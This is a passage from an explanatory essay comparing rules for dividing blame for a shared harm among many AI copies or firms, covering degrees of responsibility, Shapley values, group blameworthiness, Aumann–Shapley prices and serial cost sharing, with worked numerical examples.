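The graded rule fits people's judgments only slightly better than a yes-or-no test of whether the player was pivotal. The two made very similar predictions in this experiment, so the overall correlations do little to distinguish them. The better evidence for degrees is that people gave non-pivotal players some responsibility, and gave them more when fewer changes were needed to make them pivotal. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) accordingly claims only that the rule and people's judgments agree at "a qualitative level". The detailed results also concern small teams, with k no higher than 3, so they don't show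 whether people would hold a copy responsible to degree 1/4,001 or distinguish that from zero.

### Diluting the score

If each copy were penalized according to its degree of responsibility, a deployer could lower every copy's penalty by running more copies. The first extra copy would have the largest effect, since going from 6,000 senders to 6,001 cuts each copy's degree from 1 to 1/2.

A deployer can even reduce its own total by adding copies. Suppose companies A and B each run 5,000 copies, so each company's degrees add up to 1.25. If A doubles its copies to 10,000, each copy's degree falls to 1/9,001. A's total drops to 1.11 and B's to 0.56, although A now sends twice as many requests and B sends as many as before. Under Braham and van Hees's count, A's share would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

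Dilution does not always lead to a bad decision. Once 206,000 copies are sending, each copy's penalty falls below its 5-unit gain, so they all continue. Saving the service would then require 200,001 copies to stop, giving up 1,000,005 units to prevent 1,000,000 units of damage. Letting the service fail is therefore the better choice if the gains are real.

A company could lower the charge on each useful copy by padding, which means adding copies that send worthless requests. If a company with 10,000 useful copies added 196,000 of these, the charge on each useful copy would fall to slightly less than 5. Each useful copy would then send its request, so the company would gain 50,000 units and cause 1,000,000 units of damage. Padding works if the designer trains each copy on its own score, but the company would lose by it if it had to cover the charges on all its copies, because the degrees of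 responsibility in this example always add up to more than 1 and the total charge would exceed 1,000,000.

The best reply is that a degree of responsibility describes a situation and was never meant to set penalties. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also use it to check how well a system tolerates faults, where a low degree is desirable. If a component has a degree of 1/3, the system can survive two simultaneous failures. Likewise, a degree of 1/4,001 is correct here because the service would still have failed without any 4,000 of the requests.

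They also point out that American tort law often doesn't reduce one wrongdoer's legal responsibility when another contributed to the same injury. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Her degree of responsibility is still 1/2, regardless of how much the court makes her pay.

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest how the two questions might fit together. They define an individual's blameworthiness by how much the action raised the probability of the outcome, reduced if the alternative would have been burdensome. In their example, many fishermen overfish and the stocks collapse. If each justifiably expected the others to overfish, each may have much less than an equal share of the blame. But if the fishermen are treated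 as a single agent, their blameworthiness is close to 1, because together they could have saved the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose assessing the group first, and think that Chockler and Halpern's degrees could then help divide the blame among its members.

Adding copies wouldn't reduce the collective's blame under this approach. But the degrees would need rescaling before they could divide that blame among the copies, because they add up to 2.5 rather than 1. For identical copies, rescaling gives 1/10,000 each, which is the same as the average effect. So the reply supports using the degree as a description, but it doesn't give the designer a new number to assign to each copy.

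Chockler and Halpern themselves thought that some cases needed a finer measure. Their definition gives a degree of responsibility of 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, although responsibility seems more diffuse in the larger election. They mention that Halpern had begun work with the economist Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that would use the Shapley value to distinguish the two cases.

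## The case for Shapley shares

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group does together among its members. It distinguishes the two elections that Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility treat alike. The lone voter in a 1–0 election gets a share of 1, while each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election gets 1/100. Unlike the degrees, the shares always add up to the total.

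### Every order of arrival

Shapley values divide blame by treating the contributors as if they arrived one at a time, with each blamed for the harm its arrival adds. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that harm over all possible orders of arrival.

Suppose three companies send requests to the public service, which again fails at 6,000 requests, causing 1,000,000 units of damage. Company A sends 5,000, B sends 3,000 and C sends 2,000. The companies can arrive in six orders.

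| Order of arrival | Requests after each arrival | Company that brings the service down |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5,000, 8,000, 10,000 | B |
| A, C, B | 5,000, 7,000, 10,000 | C |
| B, A, C | 3,000, 8,000, 10,000 | A |
| B, C, A | 3,000, 5,000, 10,000 | A |
| C, A, B | 2,000, 7,000, 10,000 | A |
| C, B, A | 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 | A |

A brings the service down in four of the six orders, so its share is 666,667. B and C each do so in one order, so their shares are 166,667 each. By contrast, the marginal effect is 1,000,000 for A and 0 for both B and C. B sends 50% more requests than C but has the same share, because either of them can bring the service down with A and neither can without A.

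The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Write v(S) for the harm that a set S of contributors would do if only they acted, |S| for the number of members in S, and n for the number of contributors. The Shapley value of contributor i is the sum, over all sets S that don't include i, of

[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For company A, this proportion is 1/6 for the set {B}, 1/6 for {C} and 1/3 for {B, C}. A causes the full damage when it arrives after any of these sets, so its share is 2/3.

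Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total harm. Symmetry means that two contributors who would add the same harm to every group have equal shares. The null-player property means that a contributor who would add no harm to any group has a share of 0. Additivity means that if the same companies also damage a second service, each company's share of the combined damage is the sum of its shares for the two services.

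### A hundred units each

If n identical copies together do harm D(n), symmetry makes their shares equal and efficiency makes the shares add up to D(n). Each share is therefore D(n)/n, whatever the shape of the damage curve. In the running example, each share is 100 units.

Averaging over random arrival orders also gives each copy a share of 100 units of harm, because it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving 6,000th and adding 1,000,000 units. Its share would still be 100 if the service failed at the first request, or only at the last, or if each request did 100 units of harm regardless of the others. A copy's marginal effect in these cases ranges from 0 to 1,000,000.

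This is the same calculation that gave the expected harm for a copy that thinks every total is equally likely. That copy weighted the totals equally because it didn't know more, and it had to change the weights if it learned more. The Shapley share weights them equally by definition, so it is 100 even if every copy can read a live count of requests.

### What the copies do when they pay their shares

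Suppose each copy pays its Shapley share of the damage. When all 10,000 are sending, each copy gains 5 and pays 100, so copies stop until 5,999 are left, as they did under the charges for membership and for degrees of responsibility. The charge per copy rises as others stop, reaching 167 when 6,000 are sending. When one more stops, the harm no longer occurs and the charge falls to zero. No copy rejoins, because it would pay 167 to gain 5.

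If fewer than 5,999 copies are sending, idle ones join. So copies that decide one at a time end up with 5,999 sending, the best state, wherever they start. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (2014) cites a result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that explains why the copies stop switching. Charges based on Shapley values always produce a potential game, in which a single function of everyone's actions rises whenever one agent improves its own reward. There are finitely many possible states, so this function can't keep rising forever, and the agents eventually stop changing their actions.

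Shapley charges also ensure that G, the copies' total gains minus the damage, can't be negative in a stable state. Any copy can get 0 by holding back, so no copy gets less than 0 in a stable state. The charges add up to the damage, so the copies' rewards add up to G. Under difference rewards, the copies could get stuck with G at −950,000.

But a stable state can fall short of the best one. If each request gained 200 units instead of 5, all 10,000 copies would send one, with 100 units deducted for each, and G would be 1,000,000. If only 5,999 had sent one, G would have been 1,199,800. Shapley shares have the same fault in the crowded bar puzzle, since for identical visitors the Shapley value is the equal split that attracts too many of them.

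The running example also has a worse outcome if the copies decide simultaneously. All 10,000 then respond to the charge of 100 by stopping, and give up the 29,995 units that 5,999 of them could have gained. If they all see that the service is idle and return, the service fails again.

Copies that choose independently at random can settle on sending with a probability of about 0.59, where sending and holding back are equally good. The service then fails about 3% of the time. Each copy's expected reward is 0, so G is also 0 on average, and the expected damage of about 29,500 cancels all the gains. Copies rewarded according to their expected marginal effects would have stayed further below the threshold and kept about 29,000 of those gains.

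### Alice, Bob and the money already spent

In his essay *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere argues for using Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact whenever several people contribute to a result. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to give away. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P needs both donations. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has an impact of 10. Sempere concludes that donors who maximise their own counterfactual impact will choose P and produce 15 units instead of the 20 they could have produced. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P and 10 if they fund Q and R, so Shapley values favour Q and R.

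Sempere also describes an overdetermined harm, in which ten people each replicate and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first release alone would have caused all 10 million units of damage. Each person's counterfactual impact is therefore 0, while the Shapley value assigns 1 million units to each.

The donor example does less damage to the marginal view than it seems to, because neither donor alone can choose between 15 units and 20. If Bob is funding R, Alice's $1,000 would achieve nothing at P and 10 units at Q, so she funds Q. She prefers P only if Bob has chosen it too. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* makes the same argument about four people who can save 100 lives together or 50 each alone, and claims that every apparent counterexample disappears once people consider the counterfactuals carefully. I think that is half right. Someone who expects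 the other three to work alone will do so too, and they will save 200 lives. But if the other three have already joined the group, the fourth saves 100 by joining them and only 50 by working alone, so all four work together and save 100. Each person who follows the marginal view chooses correctly given what the others do, but the group can still end up with a worse outcome than it could have reached, as happens with the 10,000 copies.

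Choosing by Shapley value can lead to a worse outcome when someone else's decision is already final. Suppose Bob has paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can now produce 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. If she compares her Shapley values, 7.5 and 10, she funds Q and the world is 5 units worse off. If she instead treats Bob's payment as fixed, she is the only player. A single player's Shapley value equals their counterfactual impact, as Sempere notes, so she would complete P.

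This repair gives people a reason to manipulate the timing of their donations. Bob can pay early to draw Alice's money to the project he prefers. Sempere also imagines Alice waiting until Bob has donated so that she can assign all 15 units to herself.

Voting is a good test of whether shares can guide a choice. Imagine two referendums, each with a million voters and a result worth $1 billion to the public. In one, polls reliably predict a win by 900,000 votes to 100,000. In the other, any result between 45% and 55% is equally likely, and the better side turns out to win with 510,000 votes.

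| Referendum | Shapley share of each winning vote | Chance that one more vote decides it | Expected effect of one more vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable landslide | $1,111 | practically 0 | practically $0 |
| Close race | $1,961 | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |

A campaigner with time to persuade one more voter should go to the close race. The shares also favor the close race, but by that measure a vote in the landslide is worth more than half as much as one there, when it is actually worth almost nothing. Multiplying a share by the chance of being decisive would be worse, because it would discount the vote twice. In the close race, it would reduce the value of a vote from $10,000 to about two cents.

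In Parfit's mine rescue, dividing credit equally led the fifth rescuer to join the other four instead of saving ten people alone. Whether Shapley shares lead to the same mistake depends on how the smaller groups are valued. If the calculation uses only what the five actually do, the shares are again equal. If it values each smaller group by the most lives that group could have saved, the fifth rescuer's share is 26 lives for joining and 28 for leaving, which favours leaving.

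The correction works because the fifth person's choice now changes only the full group's result, and that person arrives last in one-fifth of the possible orders. The share therefore moves by a fifth of any change in the total. With n people, it would move by 1/n of the change, always in the same direction as the total. But calculating the share requires knowing the best result that every possible group could have achieved.

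### Dividing the blame of a group

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had proposed assessing a group's blame before dividing it among the members. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, worked out how to do both. They define the group's blameworthiness by comparing what happened with what the group could have arranged instead:

δ × (N − c)/N

Here δ is how much less likely the bad outcome would have been under the alternative, c is the extra cost of coordinating it, and N sets how much that cost counts. The group's blame is the highest value of this expression over all feasible alternatives. In their version of the overfishing example, a lake's fish will die out if at least 10 of 100 fishermen overfish, and all 100 do. If no two fishermen speak the same language, the cost of coordinating is so high that the group's blame is close to 0. If they could easily have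 imposed an effective fine for overfishing, the group's blame is close to 1.

Friedenberg and Halpern then calculate the same kind of blame for every subgroup and use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members. If the copies could coordinate at no cost, any 4,001 of them could have saved the service, so the group's blame is 1 and each copy's is 1/10,000. Multiplying each copy's blame by the damage again gives 100 units. If coordination cost enough to halve the group's blame, each copy's charge would fall to 50 units, and half the damage would remain uncharged.

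Their other example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no and the bill fails. One of the five had believed that each of the other six was 60% likely to vote yes, and that members could raise everyone's chances by lobbying together. Changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units. Given these beliefs, the committee's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost 500 units, her blame would be 0.120 and the committee's would still be 0.390.

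A member who voted yes but otherwise had the same beliefs and costs still gets 0.022 of blame, because she could have lobbied the others. If lobbying had been less effective, the committee's blame would have fallen to 0.317. But the first member's blame would have risen slightly, to 0.079, because her vote would have mattered more.

Not everyone thinks that a group's blame must divide fully among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a definite amount contributed by each. They think he would reject the efficiency axiom.

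*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends Shapley shares to outcomes that depend partly on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. With both braking, the probability of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the Shapley shares divide only the remaining 0.88.

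To value a set of agents, Mu and Najib keep those agents' actual behaviour and assume that everyone else does the most to prevent the outcome. If only the first car fails to brake, the chance of a crash is 0.6, and if only the second does, it is 0.2. The shares are therefore

first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car has the larger share because its brakes would have been more likely to work. If the public service had a 10% chance of failing even without any requests, the same method would leave 900,000 units to divide, or 90 per copy. Mu and Najib also study agents that maximise their payoff minus a multiple of their share, which is the impact penalty U = u − μR with a Shapley share of responsibility as R.

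### Fair shares and good choices

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) tested how blame rules handle harms that several agents must act together to prevent. Four simulated agents chose between an upper and a lower path, and the group succeeded only if enough of them took the lower one. All four took the upper path. When one agent could have fixed the problem alone, the agents' marginal effects added up to more than the loss. When two would have had to change, every marginal effect was 0. The Shapley shares added up to exactly the loss however many agents had to change.

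Triantafyllou and colleagues also proved that this completeness conflicts with another property, which they call performance monotonicity. A rule is performance-monotonic if an agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that serves the group at least as well, given what the others do. No rule can have this property together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property. The running example contains a simple version of the conflict, because if 9,999 copies are sending anyway, one more request raises G by 5 but also raises that copy's Shapley charge from 0 to 100.

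Their own compromise, average participation, gives up efficiency. For every possible subset of agents, it divides the loss that the subset could have prevented equally among the members who matter, and it averages the results over all subsets. In the running example, almost every subset of the 10,000 copies has close to 5,000 members, more than the 4,001 needed to save the service, so each copy's charge is still almost 100. But if the service failed at 4,000 requests, saving it would take 6,001 copies. Almost no subset is that large, so each copy's charge would be close to zero.

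In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) found a related conflict in how people share credit. Suppose an engineer can write a program from scratch, worth 1 to the community, or build on a colleague's library to produce something worth 100, with all the value coming from the library. Shapley credit gives her 1 for the first option and 0 for the second, so she writes the program from scratch. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that efficiency, the null-player property and additivity together force credit to depend only on the option she chose. The value lost can be arbitrarily close to the full value of the best result, and replacing additivity with a weaker condition doesn't help.

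Charges for harm can fail in the same way. Suppose a copy can finish its task by a private route that does 200 units of harm, or by joining 5,999 others at the public service. Its Shapley charge for joining is 167 units, less than the 200 for the private route, so it joins and brings the service down.

Doron-Arad and Mossel can avoid the conflict by dropping additivity. One of their rules divides the value of the result equally among everyone who could have contributed to any of the available versions. The engineer then gets half of 100 if she uses the library and half of 1 if she doesn't, so she uses it. The drawback is that she gets 50 units of credit for her colleague's work. Their theorem also allows the alternatives to be built into the groups' values, as in the corrected version of the mine rescue.

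### Who counts as a player

So far the players in the running example have been copies, but they could also be the firms that run them. Suppose one firm runs 9,999 copies and another runs the remaining one. If the firms are the players, the large firm brings the service down whether it arrives first or second, so its share is 1,000,000. The small firm adds no damage in either order, so its share is 0. If the copies are the players, the same requests and damage give the large firm a total share of 999,900 and the small firm a share of 100.

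Firms can exploit this by splitting up. Suppose company A, which sent 5,000 requests in the three-company example, splits into two subsidiaries that send 2,500 each. Any three of the four companies can now bring the service down, and no two can, so each one's Shapley share is a quarter of the damage.

| Players | A's charge | B's charge | C's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 666,667 | 166,667 | 166,667 |
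| A's two subsidiaries, B and C | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 10,000 copies with one request each | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |

A saves 166,667 units by changing its legal structure, and B and C pay that amount instead. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves a similar result for people who sell data. When additional data adds less and less value, a seller who copies a dataset and offers it under two names never gets a smaller total payment and may get a larger one. For example, if two sellers hold the same data, worth 90 to the buyer, each gets 45. If one of them poses as two sellers, that seller gets 60 in total.

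Sempere shows that the way players are grouped can change Shapley shares a lot, even when nobody manipulates the grouping. The government of a state with 10 million inhabitants vaccinates 30% of them, and a charity's reminders raise this to 35%. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one player, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all essential.

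The list of players can also include the person who started the copies. Suppose all 10,000 copies act on one person's instruction and would have done nothing without it. That person's arrival brings the service down if at least 6,000 copies have already arrived, which happens in about 40% of orders. The person's share is therefore about 400,000, and each copy's share falls from 100 to about 60.

None of the four axioms determines which list of players is right. If the aim is to divide a bill, individual requests are the safest unit, because a company can't reduce its share by reorganising. If the aim is to influence decisions, the players should be the decision-makers. A firm that sets one policy for 9,999 copies makes one decision, and splitting the charge among the copies matters only if they can choose differently.

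### Two to the power of n

The general formula requires knowing how much harm every possible subset of contributors would have done, and n contributors have 2^n subsets. A team of five has only 32, so exact shares are practical for small teams of language-model agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley shares for training such agents. For 10,000 copies, the number of subsets has more than 3,000 digits.

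The usual approximation is to draw orders at random and average what each contributor adds. This works badly when a single arrival does all the damage. In the running example, a given copy is decisive in only one order out of 10,000, so estimating its 100-unit share to within about 10 units takes around a million random orders.

None of this is needed when the copies are identical. Each copy's share is then the total damage divided by the number of copies that acted, and an operator can find both numbers from a damage report and a server log. If there are a few types of copy, only the number of each type in a subset matters. With 7,000 copies of one type and 3,000 of another, there are about 21 million combinations to evaluate. The number of combinations grows quickly as types are added, but for very large populations of small contributors, an average along a single path, called the Aumann–Shapley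 price, can replace the full calculation.

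## Aumann–Shapley prices for large mixed populations

The Shapley calculation for a mixed population becomes simpler when no single copy matters much. In a random order, the copies that arrive before a given one then almost always have roughly the same mix as the whole population, so it's enough to consider a group with that mix as it grows.

### Scaling the population up from zero

If 9,000 copies of one kind and 1,000 of another arrive in random order, the first 5,000 will include about 500 of the second kind, give or take 15. The first 100 will include about 10, give or take 3. That matches the population's mix less closely, but only one copy in a hundred arrives so early.

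Write x_i for the number of copies of kind i, x for the list of these numbers, and C(x) for the total harm. A copy that arrives when a fraction t of the population is present finds about t·x_i copies of each kind i. Its own arrival adds about ∂C/∂x_i, the rate at which harm rises with the number of copies of its kind, evaluated at the population tx. All arrival times are equally likely, so its average contribution is

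p_i = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂x_i(tx) dt

This is the Aumann–Shapley price. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, states that if C is smooth, every contributor's ordinary Shapley value comes as close as you like to this integral once all the contributors are small enough.

The prices always recover the total. As t rises, the harm C(tx) grows at the rate

dC(tx)/dt = Σ x_i × ∂C/∂x_i(tx)

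Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives C(x) − C(0) on the left and Σ x_i p_i on the right. If there is no harm when no copies act, the charges add up to C(x).

### Writers and scanners

Suppose 9,000 copies each write one record to a shared database, and 1,000 other copies each scan every record. Each reading of a record does 1 unit of harm, so neither group does any harm without the other. With x₁ writers and x₂ scanners, the total harm is C = x₁ × x₂, which here is 9,000,000.

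One more writer would add 1,000 units, because every scanner would read its record, and one more scanner would add 9,000. When only a fraction t of the population is present, these figures fall to 1,000t and 9,000t. Their averages over t from 0 to 1 are 500 and 4,500.

| Rule | Charge per writer | Charge per scanner | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect | 1,000 | 9,000 | 18,000,000 |
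| Aumann–Shapley price | 500 | 4,500 | 9,000,000 |
| Flat average | 900 | 900 | 9,000,000 |

Here the Aumann–Shapley prices equal the exact Shapley values. Each pair of one writer and one scanner does 1 unit of harm, and either is equally likely to arrive second, so each gets half a unit. A writer belongs to 1,000 such pairs and a scanner to 9,000. The flat average also gives the right total, but it assigns 8,100,000 units to the writers, even though a scanner adds nine times as much harm as a writer.

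The Aumann–Shapley prices are half the marginal charges because doubling the number of copies of both kinds quadruples the harm. C is homogeneous of degree d if C(tx) = t^d × C(x). The marginal effect of each kind at the population tx is then t^(d−1) times its marginal effect at x. The price is the average of this effect over t from 0 to 1, which is the marginal effect at x divided by d. If harm came only from trios with one copy of each of three kinds, and each trio did 1 unit, the price would be a third of the marginal effect.

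When d = 1, the price equals the marginal effect, so some agents can again be assigned zero. Suppose 4,000 copies each open an account on a website, 6,000 copies each write a spam post, and every post needs a separate account. If each published post does 100 units of harm, the total harm is 100 × min(x₁, x₂) = 400,000. Accounts are scarcer than posts at every point on the scaling path, so each account-opener is assigned 100 units and each spam-writer is assigned zero, even though there would have been no harm without the spam-writers.

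With 5,000 of each, the path would run along the line where neither kind is scarce, and the derivatives in the formula would not exist there. Neyman describes an extension, due to Jean-François Mertens, that averages the derivatives over small deviations from the path. By symmetry, each copy would then pay 50.

### Thresholds on a weighted sum

The public service fails suddenly, so its damage has no derivative at the threshold either. Suppose 9,000 copies send one request each and 1,000 send five each, for a total of 14,000 requests, and the service again fails at 6,000 requests.

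First replace the sudden failure with a steep but smooth rise in damage. Harm then depends only on a weighted sum of the copies, C(x) = g(Σ w_i x_i), where w_i is the number of requests a copy of kind i sends. Write W for the total number of requests. The formula becomes

p_i = w_i × ∫₀¹ g′(tW) dt = w_i × [g(W) − g(0)]/W

The price per request does not depend on how steep the rise is. Each request's share is 1,000,000/14,000, or about 71 units, so a light sender's share is 71 and a heavy sender's is 357. For the sudden failure, averaging over random orders of arrival gives nearly the same result, because a copy that sends five requests is about five times as likely as a light sender to carry the count past 6,000.

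Neyman proved a general version of this result in 1981. The shares approach the weights as long as every weight is small compared with both the threshold and the amount by which the total exceeds it. Otherwise, the shares can differ from the weights. For example, if the service failed at the first request, every copy would be equally likely to arrive first, so light and heavy senders would each pay 100.

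The rule also fails for large contributors. Neyman compares such cases to a company with a few major stockholders and an "ocean" of minor ones. Suppose 6,000 copies send one request each and a single company sends another 4,000 all at once. The company brings the service down if at least 2,000 of the other requests have already arrived, which happens two-thirds of the time. Its share is about 667,000, although it sent only 40% of the requests.

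*On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) avoids this by treating each unit, instead of each company, as a separate player. It defines the price of a unit as its Shapley value, and each buyer pays the total for its units. The company above would pay 400,000 however it organised itself.

### From telephone bills to axioms

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the underlying theory in their 1974 book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. A game is non-atomic if no player is large enough to matter alone. *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, by Billera, Heath and Raanan, applied the theory four years later to an organisation that buys telephone services in bulk and has to bill many small users. They aimed to set fair rates that covered all the costs. Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone bills.

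In 1982, two pairs of researchers justified the prices without using game theory. Billera and Heath, in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, and Leonard Mirman and Yair Tauman, working independently, showed that a short list of requirements leaves only one possible pricing rule. In Mirman and Tauman's version there are five. Two are efficiency and additivity, as for the Shapley value, and the other three are:

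- If producing more never lowers the cost, no price is negative.
- Changing the unit of measurement, say from kilograms to tonnes, changes the price only in proportion.
- Goods that affect the cost in the same way have the same price.

The last requirement prevents relabelling from changing prices. If a factory makes red and blue cars at the same cost, painting more of them red can't change the price of a car.

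Mirman, Tauman and Israel Zang give an example in Young's *Cost Allocation* (1985) that would also apply to two kinds of job on shared servers. A firm makes 40 units of product A and 200 of product B. Its cheap machine has 400 minutes available, and B uses all of them, at $3 a unit. The firm therefore makes A on a second machine, at $10 a unit instead of the $1 it would cost on the first. The total cost is $1,000, and a simple bill would charge A $10 a unit and B $3.

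But A is expensive only because B takes up capacity on the cheap machine. Until production reaches 10/11 of its actual level, everything fits on that machine, and the marginal costs are $1 for A and $3 for B. Beyond that point, another unit of A costs $10, and another unit of B costs $21 because it pushes two units of A onto the second machine. Averaging these marginal costs along the path gives $1.82 for A and $4.64 for B.

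The ordinary Shapley value, with the two products as players, gives prices of $5.50 for A and $3.90 for B. If the firm's accountants listed ten units of B as a separate product, A's price would fall to $4.75, but the Aumann–Shapley prices would stay the same.

In *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, Samet and Tauman (1982) dropped the requirement that charges add up to the total. The other four requirements allow a family of rules, each a weighted sum of marginal costs along the scaling path. Marginal pricing puts all the weight on the actual population, t = 1, while Aumann–Shapley pricing spreads it evenly from t = 0 to t = 1, so the two differ here only in how they weight population sizes. If prices must also be non-negative whenever costs are non-decreasing near the actual population, regardless of how costs behave elsewhere, the only remaining rule is marginal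 pricing, up to a constant multiple.

Young derived the same prices by considering managers whose bonuses depend on the costs assigned to their divisions. He required that if a product's marginal cost falls at every level of production, its price must not rise. Together with a symmetry condition, this requirement again leaves only the Aumann–Shapley rule. For AI copies, the requirement would mean that a developer who makes one kind of copy less harmful at every scale never faces a higher price per copy as a result.

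### Serial cost sharing

The main alternative to Aumann–Shapley prices is the rule proposed in *Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992), which protects light users from heavy ones. Every user pays an equal share of what the total cost would be if everyone demanded as little as the lightest user, who pays nothing more. The remaining users split equally the extra cost of raising their demand to that of the next lightest user, and so on up to the heaviest.

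Suppose three companies send 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 requests, and the damage, in thousands of units, is the square of the total number of requests in thousands. The 8,000 requests do 64,000 units of damage. If each company sent only 1,000 requests, the damage would be 9,000, so the first company pays a third of that, 3,000. Raising the other two to 2,000 each would add 16,000, which they split equally, so the second company pays 3,000 + 8,000 = 11,000. The third pays the same 11,000 plus the remaining 39,000, for a total of 50,000.

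| Company | Requests | Serial charge | Aumann–Shapley charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 11,000 | 16,000 |
| Heaviest | 5,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 |

If the heaviest company doubled its requests, the lightest would still pay 3,000 under the serial rule. Its Aumann–Shapley charge would rise to 13,000.

This protection makes behaviour easier to predict. When costs rise ever faster with demand and users have standard economic preferences, Moulin and Shenker's rule leads to a single equilibrium. Users can find it by repeatedly ruling out choices that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and no group can gain by deviating from it together. Friedman's *Strategic Properties of Heterogeneous Serial Cost Sharing* extends these results to users who demand different goods.

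The serial rule works less well for a sudden failure. If three companies sent 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 requests to the original public service, each would pay a third of the damage, because three companies sending 2,000 each would be just enough to bring it down. If the third company sent 1,999 instead, it would pay nothing and the other two would each pay half, or 500,000.

*Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Purchasing a Shareable Resource* (2014) explains that the Aumann–Shapley and serial rules both add up marginal costs along a path from zero to the actual demands. The Aumann–Shapley path raises all demands in proportion to their actual levels. The serial path raises them at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its actual level. If one company ran the 9,000 writers and another the 1,000 scanners, the serial path would raise both to 1,000 and then add the other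 8,000 writers alone. The writers' company would pay 8,500,000 and the scanners' company 500,000. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, each would pay 4,500,000.

The serial charges also depend on the choice of unit. If the second company counted each scanner as nine small processes, both demands would be 9,000 and each company would pay 4,500,000.

Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, showed that some such weakness is unavoidable. They considered rules that charge nothing to a user who adds no cost and that, when a cost is the sum of separate costs, bill each user the sum of their shares of those costs. They compared four further properties. Scale invariance means that changing units doesn't change anyone's bill. Demand monotonicity means that a user who demands more never pays less. Average-cost pricing means that when all users demand the same good, everyone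 pays the same price per unit. The fourth property caps each user's bill in the same case.

| Method | Properties that single it out |
|---|---|
| Averages over orders of arrival, with users as players | Scale invariance, demand monotonicity |
| Serial cost sharing | Demand monotonicity, upper limit |
| Aumann–Shapley prices | Scale invariance, average-cost pricing |

No other combination of the four is possible. Aumann–Shapley prices therefore can't guarantee demand monotonicity, and the spam example shows how severe the failure can be. Suppose one company runs the 4,000 account-openers and is assigned the full harm of 400,000. If it adds 5,000 more, the spam-writers become the scarce kind, and the company's share falls to zero even though its addition raised the harm to 600,000.

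A company that can start copies cheaply could exploit this. Using companies as players would prevent that, but companies could then lower their bills by splitting up, as in the last section. The serial rule has the same problem. The heaviest company in the first table could cut its charge from 50,000 to 35,000 by dividing into five subsidiaries with 1,000 requests each. According to *On demand responsiveness in additive cost sharing* (2004), when several users all raise their demands together, Aumann–Shapley prices can let every one of them pay less, while a version of the serial rule can't.

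### Where the formula falls short

The scaling path keeps the mix of copies fixed, but real deployments rarely grow that way. If all 9,000 writers had been running before anyone launched a scanner, the database would have been unharmed until the scanners arrived. Following that history would assign the whole 9,000,000 to the scanners, and the reverse order would assign it all to the writers. The axioms select the scaling path because it treats the kinds evenly, whether or not the population actually grew that way.

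An operator also needs to know the damage function at populations that may never have existed. The formula requires much less of this information than the full Shapley calculation, since only mixes close to the actual one matter. But an operator can't tell from a damage report for 10,000 copies how much damage one more scanner would have added to a population of 900 writers and 100 scanners. An operator who expanded the deployment in stages could estimate this by briefly varying the number of each kind at every stage.

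Some harm is the same however many copies act. Suppose the database also needs a 900,000-unit inspection as soon as any copy uses it. The formula omits this fixed harm because it only adds up gradual changes. Mirman, Tauman and Zang would include it by raising every price by the same percentage, to 550 for a writer and 4,950 for a scanner. Averaging over random orders would instead give each copy a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming first and triggering the inspection, adding 90 to both prices. Mirman, Tauman and Zang object to equal charges per unit because the result depends on what counts as a unit, which is a problem if one large copy can do the work of nine small ones.

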